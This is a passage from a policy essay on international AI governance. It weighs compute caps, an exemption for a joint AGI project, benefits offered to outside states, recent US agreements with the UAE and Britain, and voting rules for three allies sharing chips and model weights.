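In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) argues that companies race towards dangerous systems because each fears the others. If everyone else were capped, a single project could wait for evidence that the next model was safe before training it. Forethought makes a similar argument for a project with a large lead: even a pause of a few months at a critical stage could be very valuable, and only a developer without close rivals could risk one.

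But to build that lead, Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and it accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The project would have to speed up AI development before it could slow it down, and its members might find reasons not to stop.

#### The objection

One critic of exempting a joint project replies that the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, which is as true of an international body as of a company. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, the critic argues, states will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is high enough that people are unsure whether exceeding it is safe, the joint project shouldn't exceed it either. The critic adds that a ban without exceptions would be easier to defend in public than a rule that lets only one group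 take the risk.

The objection is right about dangers that come from ignorance, but it doesn't cover those that come from haste. Hausenloy and colleagues partly address it by proposing that MAGIC begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it fails. This makes the exemption conditional, but somebody has to judge whether the condition is met. In Miotti's version, MAGIC would both carry out the exempt research and enforce the global cap, so it would be developer and regulator at once. The Treaty of Almelo separated these roles by leaving inspection to Euratom and the British authorities.

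A better answer is a compute limit that also applies to the joint project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The allies' run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be legal only inside that laboratory, and eight more days of training would make it illegal there too.

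#### The view from outside

A state outside the project would have to accept a limit on its own training while its rivals trained a larger model together. Belfield, who would exclude China from the project, thinks such a state would have three options: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or worse. He argues that an allied project would frighten it less than a purely American one, because the United States could hardly plan a surprise attack with so many partners watching.

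This depends on what the partners can see and stop. In his own plan, the United States hosts the cluster, guards it and makes the decisions. An excluded government would have little reason to treat consultation with allies as a safeguard. It would learn more if the project allowed inspections like those in arms control treaties and shared redacted risk assessments, as he also suggests.

Forethought would also offer outsiders benefits for complying. Countries that did not train models above the threshold without permission could buy access to some of the project's models, would receive a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty, and would share the 10% of equity set aside for them. Half of that equity would be divided in proportion to population and half equally among countries, so a country with a sixth of the world's people would get less than 1% of the project. Forethought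 concedes that its choice of founders is unjust to most of humanity but argues that it may be the most that is feasible.

### Agreements that allies have signed

Governments have begun to share access to chips on much looser terms. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and the US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE also promised to bring its rules on protecting technology closer to American ones. In November 2025, the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced NVIDIA chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

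Different parties therefore own and operate the Abu Dhabi campus, and Washington can block its expansion by refusing further export licences. These arrangements don't give the two governments a joint vote on which models may be trained on the chips.

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain signed in September 2025, is a memorandum of understanding, not a binding treaty. It provides for joint research and closer cooperation between the two governments' AI testing institutes, but it creates no common cluster. The deal also depends on progress in wider trade talks, and the United States suspended it that December when those talks went badly. A British laboratory that had relied on American computers under such a deal would have had no notice period and no committee to appeal to.

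The *Pax Silica* declaration of December 2025, which India joined in February 2026, commits the United States and a group of partners to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. It concerns who can obtain chips and leaves control of models to each government.

### Other voting rules for the three allies

Suppose A, B and C change only the rule for approving a new use. Their chips and model stay the same, and A still holds the weights. MAGIC has no voting rule they could adopt. In the third row of the table, A takes the American share of 52%, and B and C divide the rest in proportion to their chips, which gives them 30% and 18%. In the last two rows, all votes are proportional to chips, so A has 40%, B 37% and C 23%.

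| Rule | Who can approve a new use | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Present agreement | A with B or C | A |
| Urenco: unanimity | All three together | A, B or C |
| Intelsat for AGI: A has 52%, two thirds needed | A with B or C | A |
| Belfield: A decides after consulting | A | A |
| Votes by chips, simple majority | Any two | Nobody |
| Votes by chips, two thirds needed | A with B | A or B |

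For major decisions, A would need the support of either partner under the Intelsat rule, as it does under the pool's present agreement. For ordinary decisions, A's 52% would be enough on its own. The allies would have to write down which uses are major, and A would benefit from a short list.

Allocating votes in proportion to chips may not give members proportional influence. Under a simple majority, C's 23% carries as much weight as A's 40%, since any two members can win. If major decisions require two thirds, C can never change the outcome despite supplying nearly a quarter of the chips, because A and B together hold 77% and neither can reach two thirds with only C's help.

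The simple-majority rule would also breach a treaty modelled on the NPT, because B and C could outvote A, just as non-nuclear allies might have outvoted the United States in the Multilateral Force.

Unanimity protects C best, but C could hold up a use that A and B urgently needed, as the Dutch did over Brazil. It would also be harder for D to get access to the model. Urenco needs the consent of all three governments to supply an outsider, so under the same rule any ally could refuse D, whereas under Belfield's rule D would only have to persuade A.

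Under any of these rules, A could still ignore a veto because it holds the weights, and B and C might not find out. Urenco's members are less vulnerable to one another because each of the three countries has a plant on its own soil. B and C could get similar protection by having their own inspectors at A's site, with the right to read the logs and cut the power.
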